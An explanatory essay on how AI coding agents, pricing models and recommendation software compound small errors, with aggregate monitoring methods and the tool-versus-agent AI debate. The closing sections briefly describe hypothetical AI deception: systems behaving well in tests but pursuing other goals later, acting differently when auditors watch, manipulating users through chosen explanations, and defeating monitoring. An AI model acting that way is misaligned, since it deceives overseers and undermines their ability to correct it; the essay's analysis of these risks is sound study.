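The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI use probably doesn't account for the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and removed changes that affected the whole company, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase.

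The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. For every 100 pull requests before the goal was set, these figures imply roughly the following:

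| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose ninefold. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month. They took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging, even after adjusting for size.

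*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, perhaps because developers gave agents narrower tasks. Quick merging can also mean little review. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source pull requests that people and AI produced together closed without an explicit review.

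*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares review rates across 224 organisations with AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Among a highly automated group that the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

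### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because developers would probably have reverted a larger share of changes if code from the AI tools had often broken the product as soon as it was merged.

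But the number of reverts can rise even as their share of pull requests falls. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 and reverts by 1.4. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulation. In the less capable simulated team, AI agents reduced the share of software releases that failed, mostly because the team made smaller and more frequent releases, but the number of failures per week fell by only 5 percent.

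A revert also requires someone to notice a problem and trace it to a particular change, and nobody is likely to revert a second date function that works. Suppose a firm merges 1,000 changes a month, 5 percent of them leave a small flaw that causes no immediate trouble, and developers have time to fix 50 old flaws a month, so the number of flaws stays constant. If the firm merges 3,100 changes a month with the same flaw rate and repair time, it adds 155 flaws a month and fixes 50. After a year it has 1,260 more flaws, although the average change is no worse and the revert rate may be the same.

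The outcome is better if repairs keep pace with output. If developers fix a tenth of all flaws each month, for example, the number of flaws levels off at 500 with 1,000 changes a month and at 1,550 with 3,100. AI tools might make this possible, since they can also write repairs. At the company, AI use multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by an estimated 2.6, a larger increase than for pull requests overall. That could mean developers were clearing old flaws faster or that the new code had more flaws. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

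The researchers checked whether developers were especially likely to open a bug fix within two weeks of merging AI-written code, and found no sign of it. But a design that makes the product harder to change may not cause trouble for a year or more, and the share of AI-written pull requests reached about 90 percent only near the end of the study. The researchers acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability, and that they can't rule out harm to quality.

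### Following the code after merging

Xia and Miller looked for slower effects by tracing lines of code in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers changed or removed agent-written and human-written lines at similar overall rates, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46 percent higher for agent-written lines. When agents wrote a larger share of a project's code in one month, the project tended to need more corrective work the next month, including work by human developers. This is the most direct evidence that the problems accumulate.

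Agent-written code also needed more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review. Maintenance was about 6 percent higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of unreviewed changes. The projects chose which tasks to give to agents and which changes to review, so neither the agents nor the missing reviews necessarily caused these differences.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) had a shorter follow-up and found no general harm. It compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from humans, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5 percent for humans, 6.1 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 percent for Devin. The other three agents' rates did not differ significantly from the human rate. Possible security weaknesses appeared in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the human ones. Kraishan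 concludes that on these measures "the feared debt has not materialized".

The two studies may both be right, because developers often fix a faulty line without reverting the whole change. Xia and Miller count such fixes as corrective work, but a revert rate excludes them. Kraishan's revert rate is also approximate, because he counts any later commit that touches the file the pull request changed most and has a message describing a revert. Some of those commits may have undone a different change.

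In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of who uses AI for which tasks by running an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some first added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned other developers to extend the resulting code without AI. Whether the earlier developer had used AI made no significant difference to the later developer's speed or code quality.

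Random assignment makes the experiment stronger evidence than a comparison of existing projects, but it tested only one round of further work. If AI-written code made each round 1 percent slower than the one before, the experiment would probably not detect the difference, but after 50 rounds the work would take about 64 percent longer. The experiment also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Its lead author works for CodeScene, whose code-quality score was one of the measures.

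### The Amazon outages

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one that stopped millions of customers from checking out for six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that an internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The Decoder article adds that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes.

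Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents its staff had discussed involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had no such approval rule. According to Wharton, Amazon blamed an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information.

Even if AI-written code caused an outage, the cause could have been a single bad change that a careful reviewer might have caught. To attribute an outage to accumulated code, investigators would have to find that many acceptable changes had together made the system fragile or hard to repair. The public accounts of the Amazon outages don't describe this.

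None of these studies or reports documents a large loss at a firm from accumulated AI-written code. They do support a mechanism that could cause one, in which code grows faster than people can review it and some flaws remain for months. At the company that doubled its output, the extra work may well have been worth more than any hidden losses. If a large loss appears there, the AI tools will be only part of the cause, because managers chose to count merged pull requests and to let more changes through without human review.

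## Why reviewing single decisions misses the total, and what can detect it

Single-decision review, which checks recommendations or decisions one at a time, does little about a small error that runs through all of them. To find that error, a firm needs aggregate monitoring, which checks the running total, average or pattern of many decisions. A firm that worries about its software's recommendations will usually ask staff to review more of them, which works against a faulty line of code or a badly mispriced house because a careful reader can recognise either on its own.

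### What a careful reviewer sees

Suppose, as before, that pricing errors on individual houses have a standard deviation of 10 percent, and a shared error adds 4 percent to every offer. A reviewer stops any offer more than 20 percent away from the house's value. She would stop 4.6 percent of offers without the shared error and 6.3 percent with it. The difference is fewer than two offers in a hundred, and each extra offer she stops looks like an ordinary bad estimate.

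Most of the loss would remain even if a reviewer corrected every offer she stopped to the house's exact value. The average overpayment would fall from 4 percent to 2.9 percent, which is still about $111 million on 9,680 houses at $400,000 each. The remaining loss comes from offers that are perhaps 5 or 10 percent too high, which she has no reason to question individually because an unbiased model would also produce many of them.

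Zillow's shareholders allege, according to the court's summary in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), that no pricing expert was involved once the Zestimate became the initial offer. An expert could have caught an offer that ignored a motorway next to the house. She would probably not have noticed that Zillow was paying a few percent too much everywhere, unless someone had also averaged her corrections.

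### How many results reveal a shared error

The average error on *n* resold houses still contains some noise, with a standard deviation of 10/√*n* percent. Suppose the firm raises an alarm when this average exceeds a line that an unbiased model would cross only 5 percent of the time. For a bell curve, the line is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The firm also wants an 80 percent chance of an alarm if the shared error really is 4 percent, so 4 has to lie another 0.842 standard deviations above the line:

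4 = (1.645 + 0.842) × 10/√*n*, so *n* = (2.487 × 10/4)² ≈ 38.7.

The firm therefore needs 39 results. Halving the error quadruples the number of results needed, so finding a shared error of 2 percent would take about 155 results, and finding one of 1 percent would take about 620. Large firms reach these numbers quickly. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought about 105 homes a day, or 39 in roughly nine hours.

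Correlated errors never fully average out, so they raise the number:

| Correlation between any two errors | Results needed to find a 4 percent shared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 63 |
| 0.02 | 167 |
| 0.025 | about 1,100 |
| 0.03 | no number is enough |

At a correlation of 0.03, the firm can't distinguish a model that always prices too high from one that made a single bad forecast, however many houses from those months it examines. It has to wait for results from other periods to decide whether to repair the model. But it can find out sooner that it is losing money, because about 39 results are again enough to show whether this quarter's purchases were too expensive. That test should include overpricing caused by a bad forecast.

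The 39 houses also have to be typical. The first houses to resell are probably those in good condition or with attractive prices, so early results are likely to look better than later ones.

### The delay before results arrive

While a firm waits for results, it keeps making decisions. The number it makes before the evidence arrives is

decisions per day × days until the outcome.

If Zillow bought 105 homes a day and resold each one three to six months later, it would buy about 9,700 to 19,400 more homes before it knew how one day's offers had turned out.

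Zillow's third-quarter figures, reported by Michigan Public, suggest that it had even less evidence than this. It owned 3,142 homes at the start of July, and by the end of September it had bought another 9,680 and sold 3,032. If it had sold homes in the order it bought them, all the homes sold that quarter would have been bought in earlier quarters, and none of the 9,680 new purchases would have had a resale price. Some of the new homes must have sold quickly, but most of the quarter's resale prices were probably evidence about older offers.

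Stopping also took time. When Zillow announced the closure in November, it expected its inventory to keep growing until the end of the year because it had already agreed to buy more homes.

### Early signals at Zillow

Zillow had other evidence before it resold the new homes. Its high returns on homes in the first half of 2021 helped its accounts, but they also reflected forecasting errors well over twice as large as its target range allowed. A firm that doubted its forecasts after a miss in either direction would have risked less money until the forecasts improved. Zillow instead raised its offers and bought more homes.

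The stock of unsold homes was another warning. Zillow held 0.7 homes at the end of March for each home it had sold that quarter. The ratio rose to 1.5 at the end of June and 3.2 at the end of September. It measures how much the firm was relying on prices it had not yet been able to check, but not whether those prices were right.

The median markup on homes that iBuyers bought and resold also fell, from 6.7 percent in the second quarter to 1.8 percent in the third, according to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*. In several metropolitan areas, the typical home sold at a loss. The report covered the whole quarter and so came too late to help, but each iBuyer would have seen its own resale prices as the sales closed.

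The wider market gave a much weaker signal. Zillow (2021) reported on 19 October that the median home took nine days to find a buyer in September, one day longer than in August, and that more sellers were cutting their prices. A manager could easily have attributed the extra day to the season.

The quickest direct test would have compared Zillow's offers on homes it didn't buy with the prices those homes then sold for. Owners who declined an offer and listed their homes in September could expect a buyer within days, whereas Zillow renovated the homes it bought before selling them. This comparison can miss overpayment that comes from which owners accept, as the earlier example showed, but it would have detected a percentage that managers had added to every offer.

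### A running sum of the errors

A firm testing for a shared error doesn't know when the error will begin. If it averages all its results since January, six good months can hide a bad August. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by adding up recent errors and discarding the history whenever the total falls to zero. For the error *e*<sub>i</sub> on the latest resold house, in percent, the new sum is

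*C*<sub>i</sub> = max(0, *C*<sub>i−1</sub> + *e*<sub>i</sub> − *k*).

The allowance *k* is an amount the firm subtracts each time so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, recommends setting it at half the shift one wants to detect quickly. For a shared error of 5 percent, *k* is 2.5. The firm raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit *h*, here 80. Six illustrative results would give:

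| House | Pricing error | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9% | 6.5 |
| 2 | −12% | 0 |
| 3 | +14% | 11.5 |
| 4 | +3% | 12.0 |
| 5 | −4% | 5.5 |
| 6 | +16% | 19.0 |

None of these errors would stand out when the typical error is 10 percent, but the sum has begun to rise. The textbook chapter gives a longer example of 15 simulated readings, in which the true average rises after the seventh. Every reading stays within the normal limits, but the sum crosses the alarm threshold at the twelfth.

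*XCHART Statement* (1999), software documentation by the SAS Institute, tabulates how many results such charts need, on average, before they signal an error. With these settings and independent errors, a false alarm occurs on average once in about 737 results. The chart takes an average of 29 results to detect a shared error of 5 percent and 84 to detect one of 2.5 percent. A standard approximation that reproduces those figures gives about 40 for an error of 4 percent.

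A reviewer who questions only houses on which the firm overpaid by more than 30 percent would have almost the same rate of false alarms, one in 741 results. With a shared error of 4 percent, she would wait an average of 215 results before questioning anything, and that single house would look like bad luck.

The advantage over other aggregate checks is smaller. A firm that tested successive batches of 39 results would get one false alarm in 20 batches, or 780 results, and would need 49 results on average to find an error that began at the start of a batch. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adding up the results instead of reviewing decisions one at a time.

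Zillow was selling about 33 homes a day, so one false alarm per 737 results would mean one about every three weeks. Staff who investigate false alarms that often may stop taking alarms seriously. Raising the limit from 80 to 100 reduces false alarms to about one per 2,070 results. Detecting a 4 percent error then takes about 53 results instead of 40, but a firm with this many sales can use the stricter limit because the delay is less than half a day.

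CUSUM is slightly slower than a check on single readings when the change is very large, so quality engineers often run both. Its main weakness here is that it needs outcomes. Zillow might collect forty results in little more than a day, but each would come from a home it had bought months earlier. The firm could use earlier evidence, such as an independent valuation a month after purchase, though this would be noisier and might contain the same forecast error.

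### Limits on cumulative change

A firm can limit the total change in rents without waiting for an outcome. Suppose a landlord lets auto-accept raise rents by up to 8 percent a week, as in the earlier example, but also caps them at 12 percent above the rent at the start of the quarter. A rent of $1,800 can still rise to $1,944 in the first week, but in the second week it can reach only $2,016 unless a manager approves more.

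The limit's effect depends on which rent it is measured from. If it restarts every quarter from the latest rent, four increases of 12 percent compound to 57 percent in a year. Measuring from the lowest rent of the past twelve months would prevent this, but in a market where rents really are rising fast, it would also send many more increases to a manager, who might then approve them in bulk.

A limit on each apartment's rent increase doesn't keep the total increase small either. If the software raises the rent on 1,000 apartments from $1,800 to $1,890, tenants pay $90,000 more a month, although no rent has gone up by more than 5 percent. The landlord would need a separate limit on the average increase.

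### Limits on unresolved decisions

Where outcomes take months, a firm can limit how many decisions it has open at once. It would need to keep

open decisions × amount at stake in each × plausible shared error

below a loss that it can accept. Suppose Zillow's managers had been willing to lose $100 million to one shared error and thought that the error could reach 7 percent. At $400,000 a home, they could have held about 3,570 homes. Zillow already had 3,142 at the end of June and was adding about 72 a day, so it would have reached the limit in six days. After that, it could have bought homes only as fast as it sold them, at about 33 a day instead of 105.

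The total should also include homes under contract. The homes that Zillow owned at the end of September and those it bought in the next quarter came to about $7.4 billion, more than twice the $3.2 billion it had in cash and investments. Each percentage point of error in the price forecast would cost about $74 million.

Such a limit works even when nobody knows anything is wrong, but the plausible error is hard to choose. Barton told investors that Zillow's forecasts had missed by much more than the company had modelled as possible, so a limit based on that model would have been too loose. It would be safer to take the plausible error from a bad period in the housing market's history than from the pricing model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

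The limit also restricts growth, which managers may not accept. Barton's goal of 5,000 homes a month would have meant holding 15,000 to 30,000 unsold homes at a time if each took three to six months to resell. A 7 percent error would then cost $420 million to $840 million. Barton gave a similar reason for closing the business in November, saying that running it at the necessary scale would probably put the whole company at risk at some point.

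### Random holdouts

A firm could keep measuring the baseline by having staff make a random share of decisions, called a holdout, without seeing the recommendation. This would be a small, permanent version of the trial at the aluminium seller.

Suppose a landlord withholds the software's recommendation for one apartment in ten and compares the rents its managers set with and without it. If rents vary by 10 percent for other reasons and the errors are independent, the same test as before needs 43 apartments without recommendations and 387 with them to detect an average influence of 4 percent. The landlord can make this comparison as soon as the managers have set the rents, but it measures only how far the software moved them. The landlord still has to wait for leases and vacancies to learn whether the change was profitable.

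Zillow could have tested the alleged overlays on its offers in the same way. If it had left the overlay off a random tenth of offers, it would have known within days how much the overlay raised the price and how many more owners accepted because of it. Months later, it could have compared the resale margins on the two sets of homes.

A firm that runs a holdout gives up some good recommendations. A manager who has followed the software for years may also have come to see its rents as normal, in which case her unaided decisions are no longer a true baseline. Apartments in the same building compete for the same tenants, so a landlord would do better to withhold recommendations from whole buildings, which means withholding many more of them. Some firms also cannot operate without the model. Zillow could have withheld the overlay but hardly the Zestimate, so its holdout would have measured the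 effect of the managers' adjustment but not of the model itself.

### Checks for one-sided errors

Counting how often errors or adjustments go each way is also useful. When the model has no shared error, about half of its prices should turn out too high. With a shared error of 4 percent and the usual 10 percent scatter, the share is about 66 percent. Counting ignores the size of each error, so the firm needs about 62 results instead of 39 to detect the shared error.

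Counting is more useful for adjustments, because they are in the records before any house has resold. If upward and downward adjustments were equally likely, the chance of 20 upward adjustments in a row would be about one in a million. A former Zillow analyst recalled that by September, 90 percent of offers had been raised. The same count would also reveal the rules in rent software that pass on increases and hold back decreases, or a landlord's staff overriding only the recommended cuts.

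Adjustments that nearly all go one way can be correct. When house prices rose faster than Zillow's model predicted in the spring, the right adjustment for nearly every home was upward. A one-sided count is therefore a reason to ask why the adjustments go one way, and to check three months later whether the explanation still holds.

### How auditors add up small errors

Auditors already do this kind of work. They check a company's accounts for misstatements, and ask whether any are material, meaning large or important enough to matter to an investor. For audits of American public companies, the PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010) sets out what to do with errors that are individually too small. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates auditors.)

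The auditor has to keep a list of all misstatements except the clearly trivial ones. She may set an amount below which she ignores them, but it has to be low enough that the ignored errors would not be material even when added together. If she tests a sample, she has to estimate the total misstatement in everything the sample represents, not just add up the errors she found.

Suppose an error of $5 million would be material. The auditor tests 100 of 10,000 similar invoices and finds errors totalling $20,000, which projects to $2 million across all the invoices. She also finds a $1.5 million error in an estimate of bad debts, and $1 million of uncorrected errors from last year still affects the accounts. If all of these overstate profit, the total is $4.5 million. Each item is well below $5 million, but the total is close enough that the standard requires her to reconsider her plan, because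 errors she hasn't found could easily make up the difference. She may do more testing or get the company to correct its figures.

Under the standard, the auditor must also consider whether management is biased if every estimate in the accounts is reasonable by itself but each differs from the best-supported figure in the direction that raises profit. A reviewer of rents or offers could apply almost the same rule.

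The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from the staff of the American securities regulator, opens with a mistake much like that of reviewing decisions one at a time. A company's misstatements together raise its net income by 4 percent, but management and the auditor dismiss them because no item is off by more than 5 percent. The staff respond that nobody may rely on such a threshold alone. They add that small errors that recur over several years can become material in total.

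The staff wrote this because some companies were using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings, according to the SEC's announcement. When each item has a threshold, people know how large an adjustment they can make without being challenged. The vendor or the firm's managers could use a limit on each recommendation the same way if they want a higher total.

The bulletin also doesn't allow one error to offset another. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misstated even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount and so reports the right profit. The same reasoning applies to an insurer, because wrongly paying some claims doesn't help the patients whose claims it wrongly refused.

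An insurer could also use projection. UnitedHealth denied about 34,400 requests for skilled nursing in 2022. If reviewers read a random 200 of these and found 26 wrong, they might correct those 26 and stop there. An auditor would project about 4,500 wrongful denials from the same sample and ask for an explanation of the process that produced them.

The comparison with auditing is limited because an auditor can check accounts against accounting rules, but no rulebook gives the correct rent for an apartment. Auditing also happens after the fact. Zillow already owned the homes when the accounting check that led to its write-down found the problem.

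### Totals that a firm cannot see or does not want to reduce

All these methods work fairly well for overpayment by a single firm, because the firm bears the loss, eventually learns the resale price, and has records of every offer. A limit on unsold homes in June 2021 would probably have helped Zillow more than a better chart in September, because the limit wouldn't have required waiting for resale results.

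A single landlord using the same methods would miss a market-wide rise in rents, because its neighbours' rents rise too and a holdout in its own buildings doesn't change what those neighbours charge. Only the vendor or a regulator is likely to have enough current data to compare many landlords with and without the software. An employer with few applicants would also need the vendor's data on more applicants to apply the four-fifths test.

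Monitoring also achieves little when managers want the total effect. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), shareholders allege that Zillow's managers raised offers by as much as 7 percent to catch up with competitors. If so, the managers would have learned nothing new from an alarm reporting the increase. CVS didn't need a chart to discover that its denials saved money, since it had calculated the savings.

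In such cases, it matters who receives the warning. According to the SEC staff's bulletin, an auditor who finds an illegal act must make sure that the audit committee of the company's board knows about it, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. This applies even if the misstatements cancel out. A firm could likewise send its monitoring reports directly to the board, bypassing the managers whose targets depend on the total. If the board also wants that total, the people with a reason to object are outside the firm and seldom have its records.

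## Can a system that only advises steer a firm?

RealPage answers its critics by pointing out that landlords can decline any recommendation, and UnitedHealth by pointing out that a doctor makes every denial. Both replies draw on a more general argument that a system which only gives advice cannot do much harm:

1. The system only outputs information.
2. A person can refuse each recommendation.
3. Each decision has small stakes.
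4. Therefore, the system has little power over outcomes.

### Information, refusal and small stakes

The software in these cases mostly output numbers, but those numbers have effects because firms buy such software to act on them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, gives the example of navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. These apps only list routes, but so many drivers follow them that traffic changes, sometimes for the worse. One way this can happen is Braess's paradox, in which an extra route slows everyone down even though each driver picks the fastest way.

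Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city every morning by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and a motorway, which always takes 45 minutes. One route starts with its narrow road and the other ends with its narrow road. The drivers split evenly, so the trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. An app then finds a side street that links the two narrow roads in almost no time, and recommends that everyone take both narrow roads and skip the motorways. The advice is correct for each driver, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, but the trip now takes 80 minutes because everyone follows it.

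A driver who refuses the advice and takes a motorway needs 85 minutes. Each driver who joins a narrow road delays the others on it by only 0.6 seconds, but 4,000 such delays add up to 40 minutes. No recommendation in this example is an error, so a reviewer who checked each one would approve them all.

It also shows a gap in the premise about refusal, because people may be able to refuse each recommendation without being able to refuse their combined effect. No driver can restore the 65-minute trip alone, and no property manager can alone lower the rents in her city. Within a firm, the chief executive usually can refuse the combined effect, as Rich Barton did when he closed Zillow Offers. The right to refuse therefore protects a firm better than it protects a market, provided that someone with authority over the combined effect is monitoring it.

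People also need a reason to refuse a system's advice. Branwen expects users to check a system's answers less as they use and trust it more. He cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a system's summary of a suggestion might omit an important disadvantage or present the suggestion in the most attractive way.

Small stakes also make refusal less likely, because they make checking a waste of money. Suppose it costs $20 of staff time to check a recommendation, and one in ten has a fault that would cost the firm $100. Checking saves only $10 on average, so the firm is right not to check. Over 100,000 recommendations, the faults cost it $1 million. Checking them all would have cost $2 million, but if the faults have a common cause, finding it might cost far less than either amount.

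### The missing premise

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without another one, that many small effects have a small total. Suppose reviewers stop any recommendation that would move a decision by more than *ε*, and the effects of *n* decisions simply add up. Then

size of the total effect ≤ *n* · *ε*.

This limit is real, but it grows with the number of decisions. If reviewers had approved any Zillow offer within 4 percent of a home's value, the errors could have added up to at most the $155 million in the earlier example, and only if every error were that large and in the same direction. In the traffic example, limiting how much time a recommendation may add to a driver's trip would achieve nothing, because every driver saves time by following the recommendation.

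A firm can make the missing premise true by limiting the total directly, for example by capping the number of unsold homes. The argument then holds, but the cap, rather than the right to refuse, provides most of the protection.

### The case that the firms steered themselves

There is also a strong argument that the software did not steer these firms at all. Barton set the goal of 5,000 homes a month, and Zillow's managers allegedly raised the model's prices to buy more of them. When Barton wanted to stop, the software did not prevent him. The chief technology officer of the company that doubled its code output had set that goal. CVS calculated how much its denials saved and continued them.

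Firms with similar tools also fared differently. Opendoor and Offerpad bought homes through the same summer as Zillow but had no comparable write-down that quarter. Humana used the same vendor as UnitedHealth, and its denial rate for skilled nursing fell slightly while UnitedHealth's rose ninefold. On this view, the software was an instrument, like a spreadsheet, and the managers who chose the targets, bought the software and kept using it are responsible for the results. Saying that the software steered the firm would give those managers an excuse.

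This is largely right about CVS, and about Zillow to the extent that the allegations are true. But comparing two firms that use the same tool can only show that something besides the tool matters, not how much the tool affected them both. Measuring that requires an experiment like the aluminium seller's, in which the recommendations did change the results. Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison of neighbourhoods also suggests that shared rent software had an effect of its own, although the vendor's choices may have produced it.

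Managers also had to know the total effect of the recommendations before they could decide to stop following them. Zillow's accounts still looked healthy in August 2021, and a landlord's accounts never show the effect on a city's rents. If Workday's software treated older applicants worse, the employers using it may not have known.

A manager's responsibility for a loss does not reduce the software's part in causing it. The rough calculation for Zillow suggested that its homes would have stayed within the target range with only the overlays or only the market slowdown. If the loss required both, each was a cause because removing either would have prevented it, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage each contributed. A loss can likewise require both the software's recommendations and the managers' targets.

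### Where a large total can come from

A large total can come from an error nobody aimed at, from a goal that people built into the software or its use, or from a goal of the system's own. These would leave different evidence:

| Source of the total | Expected evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| An error nobody aimed at | The firm loses by it, or its direction changes with circumstances | Zillow's price forecasts, too low in spring and too high in summer; lasting flaws in accepted code |
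| A goal the vendor or firm built in | Rules, targets or messages that favour the result | The alleged overlays; one-way features in rent software; Cigna's list of procedures |
| A goal of the system's own | Recommendations that promote a result nobody specified, even after people try to change it | None |

AI safety researchers worry about systems with goals of their own because training can produce a goal that the developers didn't choose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system might behave as intended in training and tests but pursue something else afterwards. Evidence of this in a firm might be software that changed its recommendations when auditors were watching, or that gave worse advice to keep customers dependent on it. The lawsuits and studies contain no such evidence. The models' fitted forecasts, the vendors'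 rules and the managers' targets are enough to explain what happened.

The word "goal" can blur this distinction. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal. By their account, even a classifier that gives one category twice the weight of another has a preference. Rent software that passes on increases and holds back decreases would have one too, but according to the Justice Department, RealPage put it there.

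The hotel software that appeared to exaggerate its recommended price changes is harder to classify. If the vendor wrote the exaggeration into the code, the goal was built in. A learning system that discovered by itself that managers respond more to exaggerated figures would be closer to having a goal of its own. Garcia and colleagues' study is not evidence of such a goal, because the vendor's interest is a simpler explanation.

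The remedy for the cumulative effect of many recommendations depends on its cause. If an error is losing the firm money, the firm will usually want to correct it once monitoring reveals it. If managers or a vendor want the effect, an outsider has to object. A capable system with its own goal might try to defeat the monitoring, but these cases include no example of that.

### Tool AI

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky's critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, set out the case for AI that only advises. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished agents from tools. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports the calculation, including the action's likely consequences and other actions that score well.

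Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one for the user to follow or ignore. He wrote that such a program may misinterpret a question but won't trick anyone, because it isn't trying to bring about an outcome. Most software keeps the calculation separate from the action, so he thought programmers could build even a very advanced AI as a tool. Some people objected that programmers would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of how to make an agent safe, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

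The firms' experience is consistent with his claim about trickery, but it suggests that the separation between calculating and acting can disappear after the programmers have finished. If *A* is tomorrow's rent and *P* is revenue, a landlord who turns on auto-accept lets the software set any rent within the limits instead of only reporting it, without any change to the calculation.

Karnofsky himself expected people to relax some controls over time. He suggested that a tool could skip particular steps of human review when collecting data, once experiments had shown that those steps worked. RealPage allegedly trained its advisors to get landlords to widen their auto-accept limits as their trust grew. But trust is a weaker reason to relax controls than an experiment, since a long run of accepted rents may only mean that managers found them easy to accept.

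Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the proposal for an AI that only advises sounds safe mainly because it is stated in ordinary language. He wrote that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" was "just more English", and that the difficulties appear when one tries to specify the program. An advanced system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. If designers then require explanations that users can understand, the system has to choose among them by predicting their effect on the user.

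Both obvious ways of scoring an explanation's effect on the user can go wrong. If the system scores explanations by how accurate they make the user's beliefs, it may choose a true statement that leads him to do something terrible. Scoring them by how good the outcome is may lead it to choose a false statement that gets him to do what it predicts is best. The hotel software's exaggerated price changes may be a mild example of advice chosen for its effect.

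Yudkowsky also admitted that he had made little progress in specifying what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. The car parts retailer's trial gives a small part of the answer, since buyers' overrides increased profit for new products, where the buyers had information the software lacked. But the trial measured profit, and a human might add safety even when she doesn't increase profit.

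### Why tools become agents

Branwen argues that even a safe tool would not remain one for long, because agents are worth more to their users. Nobody wants directions as such, he points out. People want to arrive. A human who approves each step also limits how fast a process can run. If she accounts for half the time each decision takes and the software becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

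1 / (0.5 + 0.5/*k*),

which can never exceed 2. The better the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing her. In fast trading, he adds, firms can't afford many human checks, which makes it hard for people to find a fault before the losses mount, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital.

The quality of the advice can have the same effect. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, people at first improved the results by choosing among the program's suggested moves. According to Branwen, from around 2007 teams increasingly won because an opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

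Several of the firms faced this pressure. The hotel managers were too busy to change prices as often as would have been profitable, and the company that doubled its output let many more changes through without human review. But people don't always give in to the pressure, since many landlords continued to refuse recommendations. Branwen acknowledges that regulation and fear of large failures may slow the change.

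He also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect and how long to work on a problem. The firms' experience doesn't test this claim.

### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, than goals they care about, such as preventing crime. At first, people notice when a measure stops reflecting what they want, and they correct it. As the systems become more complex, the corrections also require machine learning and begin to serve measurable goals too. Christiano thinks there may never be a definite moment when everyone recognises that things have gone wrong. In the short term, he writes, the process would look much like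 familiar problems such as corporate lobbying.

Firms do pursue metrics that diverge from their goals. Zillow counted homes bought, and the software company counted merged pull requests. But people chose these metrics, and a firm without any software could have made the same mistakes. These cases are better evidence that institutions are vulnerable to this problem than that machine learning makes it worse.

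The systems Christiano has in mind are also far more capable. A summary of the discussion of his essay has the heading *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. In the comments, Christiano wrote that by the time things had gone wrong, the problem would involve facts too complicated for humans to understand. Zillow's problem was hard to see in any one file, but anyone could understand it once the company compared what it had paid for its homes with what they would sell for.

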